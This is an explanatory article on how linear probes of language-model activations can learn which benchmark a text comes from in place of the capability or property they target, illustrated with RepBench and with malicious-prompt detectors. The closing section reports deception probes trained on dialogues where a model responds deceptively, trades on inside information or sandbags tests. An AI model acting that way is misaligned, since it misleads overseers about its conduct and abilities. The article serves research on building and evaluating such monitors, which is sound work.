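# Source-Identity Confounds in Capability Probes: When a Probe Learns the Dataset Instead of the Capability

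## What a capability probe is and where its negative examples come from

A capability probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether a text calls for a given capability, such as mathematical reasoning or translating code. It takes far less computation to run than a second model that reads the first one's output. To train a probe, researchers collect texts that call for the capability (the positives) and texts that do not (the negatives), run them all through the model, and fit the classifier to the resulting internal states. The positives usually come from a few published benchmarks, which are collections of test questions, and the negatives from a pool of many other benchmarks. A probe can therefore succeed by identifying which benchmark a text came from, without responding to the capability.

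### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state, which is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. In most current language models, a token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Capability probes commonly read that one. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) use the hidden state at the final token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. One of the baselines in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead scores every token and averages the scores.

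The choice of token matters. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple true and false statements and usually read the activation over the closing punctuation mark. When they read it over the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

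s = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score s measures how far along that direction the text lies. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to measure how well each layer of a network separates the classes. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Researchers deliberately keep the classifier this simple because a larger one might compute the property itself from scattered clues. Even so, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the model may not depend on it.

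### Two ways to find the direction

The cheaper way needs no training. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Positives at (3, 5) and (5, 5) average to (4, 5), and negatives at (0, 1) and (2, 1) average to (1, 1), so the direction is (3, 4). Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, score a new text by its distance along this direction from μ, the midpoint between the two averages:

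score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here the midpoint is (2.5, 3) and the length of w is 5. A text at (4, 4) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7, on the positive side. A text at (1, 2) scores −1.7.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and searches for the w and b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative, and the last term keeps the weights small. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.9. The text at (4, 4) again scores 1.7, which becomes a probability of 0.85. If that text is a positive, it adds 0.17 to the sum; if it is a negative, it adds 1.87. The fit therefore responds most to texts that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, whereas difference in means uses nothing but the two averages. Logistic regression can separate the classes better where the averages are a poor guide,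 as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

Logistic regression separates the classes better, but it can miss the direction it was meant to find. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the texts also vary in some way unrelated to the label, and the model encodes that variation along a direction that overlaps the one of interest. Logistic regression then tilts away from the direction of interest to reduce the interference. The difference in means is unaffected, because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction.

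That protection fails whenever the other feature correlates with the label. The feature then survives the subtraction, and logistic regression can also use it to predict the label. Matched pairs are one defence because, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. A positive and a negative drawn from unrelated benchmarks may share very little for it to cancel.

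Probes are usually evaluated by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. If two positives score 1.7 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.9, −0.3 and −1.7, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. But it depends on which positives and negatives are compared. A mathematics probe with fixed weights could reach 1.0 against restaurant reviews and do much worse against physics problems.

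### What a text demands and whether a model can meet it

Choo and colleagues probe for what a query requires. Their labels record whether answering takes outside information, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request changes anything in the world. One of their trickier queries mentions a report titled "Current Stock", states that it lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the query already contains the answer, so the correct label is "no outside information needed". The label would be the same for any model, including one that got the answer wrong.

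Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They labeled each question by having the model answer it and marking the answer. The label depends on both the question and the model, so the same question can get a different label with a stronger model.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes predicted a property of the problem (its difficulty for students) better than a property of the model (its success rate). They used about 4,000 competition problems that had both difficulty ratings based on students' results and success rates for several models. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned at greater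 length, the correlation for its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 even though it solved more problems.

### How RepBench builds its examples

In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled a large shared corpus for probes of the demand kind. They collected 13,427 benchmark papers, extracted 14,896 mentions of what the benchmarks measure, and reduced these to 9,576 distinct concepts in 182 clusters. The targets are the 94 clusters that can be tested with plain text, without images or long sequences of actions. For each target, they searched public repositories for datasets, used a language model to judge which ones fitted, and cut the datasets down to representative texts. Human reviewers then examined 64 doubtful dataset-target pairings and removed 25. Every target must have at least two independent benchmarks, and the median is three.

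The finished corpus contains 46,149 texts from 353 public datasets. Li and colleagues describe compiling benchmarks into "capability representations", but they do not present a probe's output from these representations as a complete measure of what a model can do. Each label records that a text comes from a dataset paired with a target, and assigning it does not require a model to answer anything.

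The labels apply to whole datasets, so every text gets its dataset's label, even if it has little content. The sample record for "conversational emotional reasoning" is a list of eight emotion labels followed by the name of a video file. The one for "structured clinical diagnostic reasoning" is only a pointer to a file. A probe might well recognise such records by their layout, but they contain no emotional or clinical reasoning for it to detect.

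To collect negatives for a given target, Li and colleagues take texts that share no target with the positives, at most 30 from any one dataset, until they have about six times as many negatives as positives. They then split this pool into a training half and a test half, with no text in both.

For "formal mathematical reasoning", the corpus has 900 positives from six benchmarks, an average of 150 texts each. At six negatives per positive, that requires 5,400 negatives, which must come from at least 180 datasets because each can contribute at most 30. This cap keeps any single dataset from dominating the negatives, but the positives remain concentrated in a few sources.

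### A painting problem and an evening out

Li and colleagues illustrate the mathematics contrast with two texts from the corpus. The positive example comes from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The task is to find how many workers could paint 12 houses in three days if five workers, painting at the same rate, paint four houses in six days (the answer is 30). The negative example comes from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias. A 62-year-old and a 28-year-old meet for drinks after work and complain about their stressful days, and the question is "Who works in tech?"

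One text calls for mathematics and the other does not. They also differ in all of the following:

- the subject, which is house painting in one and an evening out in the other
- the people, who are interchangeable workers in the problem and two individuals set apart by age in the anecdote
- the use of numbers, as quantities to combine or as a way to tell people apart
- the way the numbers look, since the problem spells out most of its numbers and the anecdote uses digits
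- the question words, "how many" against "who"
- the kind of answer, a number or a person
- whether the text settles the answer, which the painting problem does and the BBQ scene does not
- the tense and genre, a rate stated in the present tense against a story in the past tense
- the mood, since only the second text has anyone complaining
- vocabulary and repetition, with "workers" appearing three times in the problem
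- small marks of manufacture: the BBQ text hyphenates one age and not the other, as a template filled from a list might.

Both texts have two sentences and end in a question mark, and they are 28 and 26 words long, so neither length nor the final character would separate this pair. Obvious cues can still separate whole datasets. For example, another MATH problem in the corpus is full of typesetting code for formulas, which a story about two people having drinks would not normally contain.

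The BBQ text counts as a negative example because it lacks the mathematics annotation. The recipe doesn't require anyone to check whether a negative involves mathematics, and a missing annotation is weaker evidence than a judgment that the text needs none. Nobody chose the BBQ text for its resemblance to the painting problem, and Li and colleagues state that the examples are not matched pairs.

Some datasets in the corpus contain mathematics problems but are listed under other capabilities. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, appears under "uncertainty metacognition", with a sample text about the change from ten dollars after buying a pen and some paper. A repackaged copy of MATH appears under "stepwise reasoning fidelity and verification". Two more targets, one about teaching and one about depth of reasoning, have sample texts that are plainly mathematics problems. Unless these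 datasets also carry the mathematics label, the recipe allows them into the mathematics probe's negative pool, and problems from MATH can then appear as both positive and negative examples. A probe that detected mathematics perfectly would lose points on these negatives, while one that recognised the packaging of the six positive benchmarks would not.

The loss is probably small for mathematics, since four such datasets could add at most 120 texts to a pool of about 5,400, which would lower a perfect detector's AUC by no more than about 0.02. Vaguer targets are more vulnerable. The sample text for "input robustness" is an ordinary exam question about corporate governance, and it is hard to see why exam questions from other datasets should count as negative examples.

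### Nested and crossed designs

Source identity is anything in a text, or in its activations, that reveals which dataset the text came from. Many items in the list above are part of source identity, to the extent that they recur across MATH or across BBQ. A confound is a feature that varies with the label, so a classifier can predict the label from it without using what the label is about. In a source-identity confound, that feature is source identity.

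The severity of the confound depends on how labels are distributed across sources. In a nested design, every source has only one label. The mathematics probe has this design because all its MATH texts are positives, all its BBQ texts are negatives, and each of the other datasets also has a single label. The source therefore determines the label, and a lookup table from dataset names to labels would reach an AUC of 1 on any test drawn from the same datasets, without using the content of the texts.

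In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) give an example from biology that uses thousands of mouse skull scans pooled from 23 studies. Their neural network distinguished mutant mice from normal controls with an accuracy of 0.872, but a classifier given only the study each mouse came from reached 0.874. The network mistook 68% of controls for mutants in studies that had contributed both kinds of mouse, compared with 4% in studies that had contributed no mutants. Only the studies with both kinds could reveal whether the network was detecting mutants or recognizing the study. Schuler and Schuler argue that changing the model cannot help when labels are fully nested within sources, because the data cannot show whether a prediction reflects the label or the source.

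In a crossed design, each source or format appears with both labels. The table illustrates this with the painting problem and the BBQ scene. The top-left and bottom-right questions come from the corpus, and the other two are invented to complete the crossing.

| Scene | Question that calls for mathematics | Question that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Workers painting houses | How many workers are needed for 12 houses in three days? | What are the workers painting? |
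| Two people having drinks | How many years older is the older one? | Who works in tech? |

With all four cells filled, recognising the scene no longer helps. But "how many" still appears only with mathematics, so the question words remain nested even though the scenes are crossed. Designers can cross only the features they think of. For probes that compare kinds of reasoning, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends tasks with the same layout, number of answer options and vocabulary distribution.

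A crossed design, with both labels in each dataset, is often easy to get for probes that predict a model's success, because a model answers some of a benchmark's questions correctly and others wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets of middling difficulty for their models to get plenty of both outcomes. What a text demands usually stays the same across a benchmark, so someone has to write examples with the missing labels. Choo and colleagues did this for half of their training data, generating families of eight queries that share a domain and a broad scenario and cover every combination of their three labels. In the part of their test set built from existing benchmarks, the labels are nested within datasets again. MATH supplies queries for one combination, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, supplies them for another.

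## Why a linear probe can sort texts by dataset

A linear probe is not given the name of a text's dataset, so even in a nested design it can use the source only if some boundary separates the activations of the positive datasets from those of the negative datasets. Such boundaries are easy to find in a space of several thousand dimensions, and ordinary ways of fitting a probe find them without anyone intending it.

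### The parts of an activation

Suppose that every activation is a sum of four parts:

h = m + y·c + oₛ + ε

The first part, m, is a mean common to all texts. In the second part, the capability term, c is the shift that goes with the capability, and y is 1 for texts that call for it and 0 for the rest. The source offset oₛ is the shift shared by all texts from source s, for example because they all end in a list of answer options. The noise ε is specific to each text and averages to zero within each source. This model is simplified for illustration, and real activations may not be a simple sum of these parts.

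The difference-in-means direction follows in two steps. Averaging over the positives removes the noise and leaves

μ⁺ = m + c + ō⁺,

where ō⁺ is the average offset of the positive texts. The negatives have no capability term, so they average to μ⁻ = m + ō⁻. Subtracting gives

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = c + (ō⁺ − ō⁻).

The common mean cancels, but the dataset offsets cancel only if their average is the same in both classes. That depends on which datasets supply each class's texts and in what proportions. Any remaining difference becomes part of the probe. Collecting more texts from the same datasets doesn't remove this difference, because it averages out only the noise.

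### A worked example

In an invented model, activations have three coordinates: capability, multiple-choice format and length. The capability shift c is (1, 0, 0). Both positive sources use multiple choice and both negative sources use free text. Each class has one source of short texts and one of long texts. Without noise, the positive sources lie at (1, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 1), and the negative sources at (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

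The positives average to (1, 3, 0.5) and the negatives to (0, 0, 0.5), so the direction is (1, 3, 0). Length has zero weight because it varies in the same way in both classes, while format has three times the weight of the capability. The threshold is 5, the score of the midpoint between the two averages.

| Text | Coordinates | Score | Correct label | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, positive, short | (1, 3, 0) | 10 | positive | positive |
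| Training, positive, long | (1, 3, 1) | 10 | positive | positive |
| Training, negative, short | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | negative | negative |
| Training, negative, long | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | negative | negative |
| New, free text | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | positive | negative |
| New, multiple choice | (0, 3, 0) | 9 | negative | positive |

The probe classifies every training source correctly, by a margin of 5 points, but misclassifies both new texts. No threshold would classify both correctly, because the new negative text scores higher than the new positive one.

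Logistic regression finds the same direction here. Its loss depends on the gap in score between the classes, which is w₁ + 3w₂ for weights w₁ on capability and w₂ on format. Its penalty on large weights favors producing that gap with the smallest weights possible, and a unit of weight on format adds three times as much to the gap as a unit on capability.

The outcome depends on the sizes of the two shifts. If the capability instead moves an activation by 3 and the format moves it by 1, the direction becomes (3, 1, 0) and the threshold is still 5. A free-text positive at (3, 0, 0) now scores 9 and a multiple-choice negative at (0, 1, 0) scores 1, so the probe classifies both correctly. The format offset is still part of the direction, but it is too small to change either result. A nested design alone therefore doesn't make a probe fail. Training accuracy is perfect in both versions of the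 example, so it can't distinguish them, and the size of the offsets in a real model has to be measured by experiment.

### Any label for any source

Because difference in means depends only on the two class averages, its direction sometimes can't sort the training sources. For example, if two positive sources are at (0, 1) and (10, 1), with equal numbers of texts from each, and a negative source is at (1, 0), the direction is (4, 1). The positive sources then score 1 and 41 and the negative source scores 4, so one positive source ranks below the negative one. Logistic regression can choose any weights, including (0, 1), which give both positive sources a score of 1 and the negative source 0.

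This freedom extends to many sources at once. Let μₛ now stand for the average activation of source s, and pick a target tₛ for it, +1 or −1. A linear function that hits every target must satisfy one equation per source:

w·μₛ + b = tₛ

A probe in d dimensions has d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. The equations have a solution for every choice of targets if the source averages are affinely independent, meaning that no average is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. Three points are affinely independent unless they lie on a line, and four unless they lie in a plane. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can be affinely independent.

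With more points than that, some assignment of labels always fails. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a type of classifier is the largest number of points to which it can give every possible combination of labels. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) gives it as d + 1 for linear classifiers. If four sources are badly placed, a linear probe can't fit every labeling of them. The training sources in the worked example form a rectangle, so no linear function could put one diagonal pair on the positive side and the other on the negative side. A linear function can separate their actual labels because each class occupies one edge.

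RepBench has far fewer datasets than the limit. Li and colleagues count 337 in one version of the corpus and 353 in another, a difference that matters little here. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their 12 models, has activations of 4,096 numbers, so a linear function could in principle label up to 4,097 source averages in any way. If the 337 averages are affinely independent, each of the 2³³⁷ ways to divide the datasets into positives and negatives can be produced by a linear function. One of those divisions separates datasets annotated with formal mathematical reasoning from the rest. Nearly all the others are meaningless, but a probe could fit them just as exactly, including labels assigned to whole datasets at random. This result for RepBench is calculated from the counts, and Li and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

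Affine independence is a mild requirement, because randomly placed points satisfy it with probability 1. Real datasets are not randomly placed, though, and several benchmarks built from the same exam questions could have nearly dependent averages. The equations would still have a solution, but it might need very large weights, which the penalty in logistic regression discourages. The fit may therefore not reach a separating function even when one exists.

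### Scatter within a source

A probe classifies texts, not averages. If the function hits the targets +1 and −1 exactly, a text lands on the correct side whenever its deviation from its source's average changes the score by less than 1:

|w·(h − μₛ)| < 1

Texts from one source may therefore differ enormously, provided they differ little along w.

A source-based rule works on new texts from the same datasets because those texts land close to the training texts along w. Without this condition, success on the training texts would mean very little. The mathematics probe has at most about 3,600 training texts (its 900 positives and half of its negatives), fewer than its 4,097 parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, so logistic regression with a weak enough penalty could separate them under any labels, even random ones.

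*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) analyses how scatter within clusters limits linear separation. Each cluster in the paper represents the brain's varying responses to one object, but the same geometry applies to texts from one dataset. Finite clusters fall between two extremes. When the scatter shrinks to nothing, only the centres matter. When each of P clusters extends without limit in D directions of an N-dimensional space, the probe's weights must be orthogonal to all P × D directions, and the centres must be separable in the remaining N − PD dimensions.

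In the worst case, each of 337 sources in 4,096 dimensions can scatter without limit in about 11 directions and still leave enough dimensions for every labelling. Eleven directions per source use 3,707 dimensions and leave 389, while twelve would leave only 52, which is too few. Texts from a real benchmark probably vary in more than 11 directions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* estimated that describing the activations from one source takes 20.6 to 33.6 dimensions across three benchmarks. The comparison is rough, because that estimate allows for curved surfaces, while Chung and colleagues count straight directions. Still, it suggests that sorting hundreds of datasets depends on the scatter being small, not only on having spare dimensions.

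In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets, most of which contained only malicious or only harmless texts. A linear classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of texts, while always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time. A two-class probe's task is even easier, because confusing two datasets with the same label doesn't lower its accuracy.

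Fomin also compared the malicious-prompt probe with the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. About 9.2% of the probe's weight vector lay within those directions, versus 0.4% for 16 random directions. We would expect this result if source offsets had entered the probe, but also if the probe detected malice, because most of the datasets have mostly one label and malice therefore helps tell them apart. Fomin describes the result as consistent with overlap between the two signals and does not claim it proves that they are causally entangled.

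### One set of activations, many explanations

The same ambiguity appears in the algebra. In a nested design, adding any vector v to the capability shift c and subtracting it from the offset of every positive source leaves all activations unchanged. The two changes cancel in the positives, and neither applies to the negatives. The same data therefore fit more than one division between capability and source.

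In the worked example, the intended explanation has a capability shift of (1, 0, 0) and positive offsets of (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 1). With v = (−1, 0, 0), the capability shift vanishes and the offsets become (1, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 1), so the sources account for the whole difference between positive and negative texts. With v = (0, 3, 0), the capability shift grows to (1, 3, 0) and the offsets become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the two positive sources differ only in length. No statistic computed from the four training sources can distinguish these three explanations. Preferring the intended one requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that answer options are not mathematics.

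A single crossed source, one that supplies both labels, changes this. Its positives average to m + c + oₛ and its negatives to m + oₛ, so they differ only by c. For example, adding multiple-choice negatives at (0, 3, 0) to the first positive source would give (1, 3, 0) − (0, 3, 0) = (1, 0, 0), the intended capability shift.

A random split places texts from every source on both sides, so the test texts have the same link between source and label as the training texts. A rule that responds to mathematics and a rule that recognises six benchmarks would give the same answers on both sides, so the test score can't show which one the probe learned. A larger test set would only measure that score more precisely. Li and colleagues found that random splits gave AUCs close to 1.0 for almost every target. They treat those figures as an upper bound because a direction can exploit "dataset fingerprints".

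*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* uses one benchmark for each of three kinds of reasoning: LogiQA for deductive, ARC-Challenge for inductive and αNLI for abductive. A probe for the kind of reasoning reached 100% accuracy on activations from Qwen3-14B, and so did a probe for the benchmark. The two results had to match because both sets of labels divide the texts into the same three groups. A permutation test, which refits the probe after shuffling the labels, put the probability of such a score arising by chance below 0.0002. But the test can't show whether the probe learned the kind of reasoning or the benchmark, because shuffling removes the labels' association with both.

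Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe the source-based route in terms of probabilities. Let x be the features of a text that do not depend on its label, such as a hospital's characteristic abbreviations. A classifier can still predict the label from them in two stages, by inferring the source and then applying that source's label rate:

P(label | x) = Σₛ P(label | source s) · P(source s | x)

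In a nested design, every label rate is 0 or 1, so the sum is the probability that the text came from a positive source. If a text's layout gives it a 0.7 probability of coming from MATH, 0.1 from another positive benchmark and 0.2 from BBQ, the prediction is 0.8, regardless of the question it contains.

Tan and colleagues mainly study sources whose label rates change after training. In one example, a clinic first submits only notes likely to mention drug abuse and later submits all its notes, so a classifier trained on the first batch predicts too many mentions in the second. Their mathematical treatment requires knowing the source of each training text. For a capability probe with nested data, knowing the source is not enough, because that source has no texts with the missing label to compare.

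### If the parts do not add up

Under the additive model, the capability shifts activations in the same direction in every source. Marks and Tegmark found an exception for truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for statements with "smaller". In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions were aligned.

A model's training after the initial phase can matter as well as its size. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a truth probe that was fitted to simple statements and then applied to negated ones about cities and countries. In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked the statements in the wrong order, with sensitivities of −1.28 and −1.43 (zero means no separation). The probe's direction seemed to encode whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of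 the word "not". In versions fine-tuned on example responses, the sensitivities were +0.69 and +3.05.

When the capability shift varies by source, the c in the difference-in-means formula becomes the average shift over the positive sources, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. A probe can then fail on a new dataset even if all source offsets are zero, because the capability has a different direction there.

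The second assumption is linear structure. If positives lay at −1 and +1 on some coordinate and negatives at 0, the two classes would have the same average, and no threshold on that coordinate could separate them. Some properties seem well suited to linear probes. According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the difference between two averages carries most of the signal for detecting a model's fabrications within a dataset, and detection falls to chance when that direction is removed.

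The separability argument doesn't depend on either assumption about the capability, because it uses only the positions of the source averages and the scatter around them. The ambiguity of nested labels doesn't depend on them either, so it remains with non-linear classifiers.

Crossed sources are more sensitive to the additive assumption. Under it, one crossed source is enough to isolate c, but one is not enough if source-specific features also vary with the label. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied this harder case, assuming both labels in every source and unlimited texts from each. They proved that if the sources do not outnumber the source-specific dimensions, some linear predictor that uses only source-specific features has a lower training loss than the best predictor restricted to features that work in every source. With more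 sources than such dimensions, invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every source, recovers the general predictor.

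## What happens when a whole benchmark is held out

In a held-out-source test, also called leave-one-benchmark-out (LOBO) or leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, researchers remove all of one benchmark's texts from the training data, fit the probe to the rest, and check whether it still ranks the removed texts correctly. The test relies on the fact that a probe can't have memorised the layout of a benchmark that was absent from its training data.

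### The procedure

Li and colleagues run the test for each of RepBench's 94 targets as follows:

1. Split the target's negative pool once into a training half and a test half.
2. Set aside one of the target's positive benchmarks.
3. Fit the probe to the other positive benchmarks and the training negatives.
4. Compute the AUC of the set-aside texts against the test negatives.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every positive benchmark has had its turn, and take the median AUC.

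Each repetition is a fold, so formal mathematical reasoning has six folds. An average fold has 750 positives for training and 150 for testing, with about 2,700 negatives in each set.

A random split would draw the 150 test positives from all six benchmarks. In the held-out test, all 150 come from one benchmark whose source offset was absent from the probe's training data. If the AUC falls, the probe had relied on features that this benchmark doesn't share with the other five. Those could be features of the layout or of the mathematics, for example if only one benchmark has geometry problems.

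### RepBench's held-out scores

Random splits gave near-perfect AUCs, but in the held-out test the mean AUC over 12 models and 94 targets was 0.778 for difference in means, 0.769 for logistic regression and 0.734 for principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most and uses the labels only to choose one of the top ten directions and its sign. Logistic regression scored highest on 38% of model-target combinations and difference in means on 30%, even though logistic regression had the lower average.

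Li and colleagues chose the best layer for each method after seeing the held-out scores, which makes the averages slightly optimistic. The effect seems small, since difference in means scored between 0.774 and 0.785 for Qwen3-8B at the four depths they tried.

The averages cover a wide range of results. The table gives some of the scores for difference in means, averaged over the 12 models.

| Target | Positive benchmarks | Held-out AUC |
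|---|---|---|
| Code generation that uses a repository's context | 2 | 1.00 |
| Formal mathematical reasoning | 6 | 0.98 |
| Numerical reasoning and calculation | 4 | 0.71 |
| Formal deductive reasoning | 2 | 0.57 |
| Scientific reasoning | 4 | 0.56 |
| Prompt and context robustness | 4 | 0.50 |
| Faithful condensed summarization | 3 | 0.38 |
| Argumentative reasoning and persuasion | 2 | 0.26 |

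Of the 94 targets, 25 score at least 0.90 and 18 score below 0.60, including five below 0.50. A score of 0.26 means the probe usually ranks the held-out positives below the negatives.

The mathematics probe loses almost no performance when a benchmark is held out, so most of its six benchmarks must share whatever it responds to. That could be mathematics or the typesetting code for formulas, which several mathematics benchmarks might contain.

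The same targets tend to be easy across models. The rank correlation between two models' scores on the 94 targets ranges from 0.62 to 0.92, with a median of 0.82, and 30 targets reach at least 0.8 on every model. Li and colleagues conclude that a target's score depends on the data as much as on the model. Because every model processed the same texts, this similarity doesn't show what the probes detect in the data. It could arise because benchmarks share a genuine demand or because they share a format.

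### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin applied the held-out test to the malicious-prompt probes described earlier. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Gandalf and Mosscap both consist of attempts to extract a password from a model with identical instructions, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 datasets to hold out. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both.

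A logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the texts randomly into five parts and tests on each part once. Holding out whole datasets reduced the AUC to 0.912. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The cross-validation scores were nearly identical across the four models, so they gave no indication that the probes on the two Qwen models would do so much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

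AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one label, because there is nothing to rank its texts against. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the folds and computed a single AUC. Every text, malicious or harmless, was scored by a probe that was not trained on its dataset. But the scores come from 17 different probes, whose scales may not match. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore come from combining incompatible scales, even where a probe still separates malicious from harmless texts within a dataset.

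Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The first accuracy column uses the official test set and the second uses the texts collected for the 17-dataset benchmark, so the texts in the two columns are not identical.

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy when the source is familiar | Accuracy when it is held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
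| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The largest fall is for jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are malicious. Knowing that a prompt comes from this dataset is almost no help in predicting its label, so a link between dataset and label can't directly explain a loss of 25 points. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points over five datasets with both labels, excluding a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Holding out a dataset may deprive the probe of training examples that show its particular kinds of attack, or what its compiler counted as malicious. Source and label can also be linked within a mixed dataset, if its compiler took the malicious prompts from one place and the harmless ones from another.

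Results for individual datasets also varied with the model and the token position. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the output of a tool, such as an online shop's product description. Probes trained without InjecAgent detected 98.9% of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. For HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, detection on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43% to 65% when Fomin read the activation a few tokens later. We therefore can't expect a held-out score for one combination of model, layer, token and dataset to carry over to another.

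### Probe weights that depend on one dataset

Fomin used sparse autoencoders to find out which parts of a probe depended on particular datasets. The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and many of these features correspond to a recognisable kind of text. The one for Llama-3.1-8B converts 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a typical token. For one jailbreak prompt (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training), the active features included ones for toxic roleplay and for chemicals or explosives.

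Fomin trained a logistic regression probe on these features and then retrained it without each dataset in turn. The retention of feature j compares its weight in the full probe, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is absent:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without the Enron emails and 0.3 without Mosscap. If 0.3 is the lowest weight after removing any one dataset, the feature's retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the weight, and a negative retention means that removing some dataset changes the weight's sign.

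Among the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) had retention below 0.5, and Fomin classified these as shortcuts. The share was 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%.

Eight of the 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so simply comparing the two classes would have raised suspicion. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, and it took removing datasets to expose them. One of these six kept 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

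A classifier trained on the sparse features also named the correct dataset more often than one trained on raw activations, for 96.6% of texts compared with 89.1%. Converting activations into more interpretable features evidently doesn't hide where a text came from.

Low retention doesn't establish that a feature is a shortcut. If Mosscap supplies most of the password attacks, removing it can leave a "password attack" feature with little weight, even though the feature describes a real kind of attack. Weight can also move between two features that carry similar information. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and the held-out test.

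### Deception probes and datasets with both labels

Deception probes predict how a model behaves rather than what a text demands, but they are a useful comparison because a single dataset can contain both honest and deceptive responses. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, released three sets of dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct responded honestly or deceptively. In one set the model plays a role, in another it can trade on inside information, and in the third it may sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test.

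Logistic regression probes trained on these dialogues transferred poorly between the three sets. The probes used activations from five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, with one probe per set for each model. On unseen dialogues from the same set, each model's probes had a mean AUC between 0.88 and 0.91. When each probe was tested on the other two sets, the mean AUC across all 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

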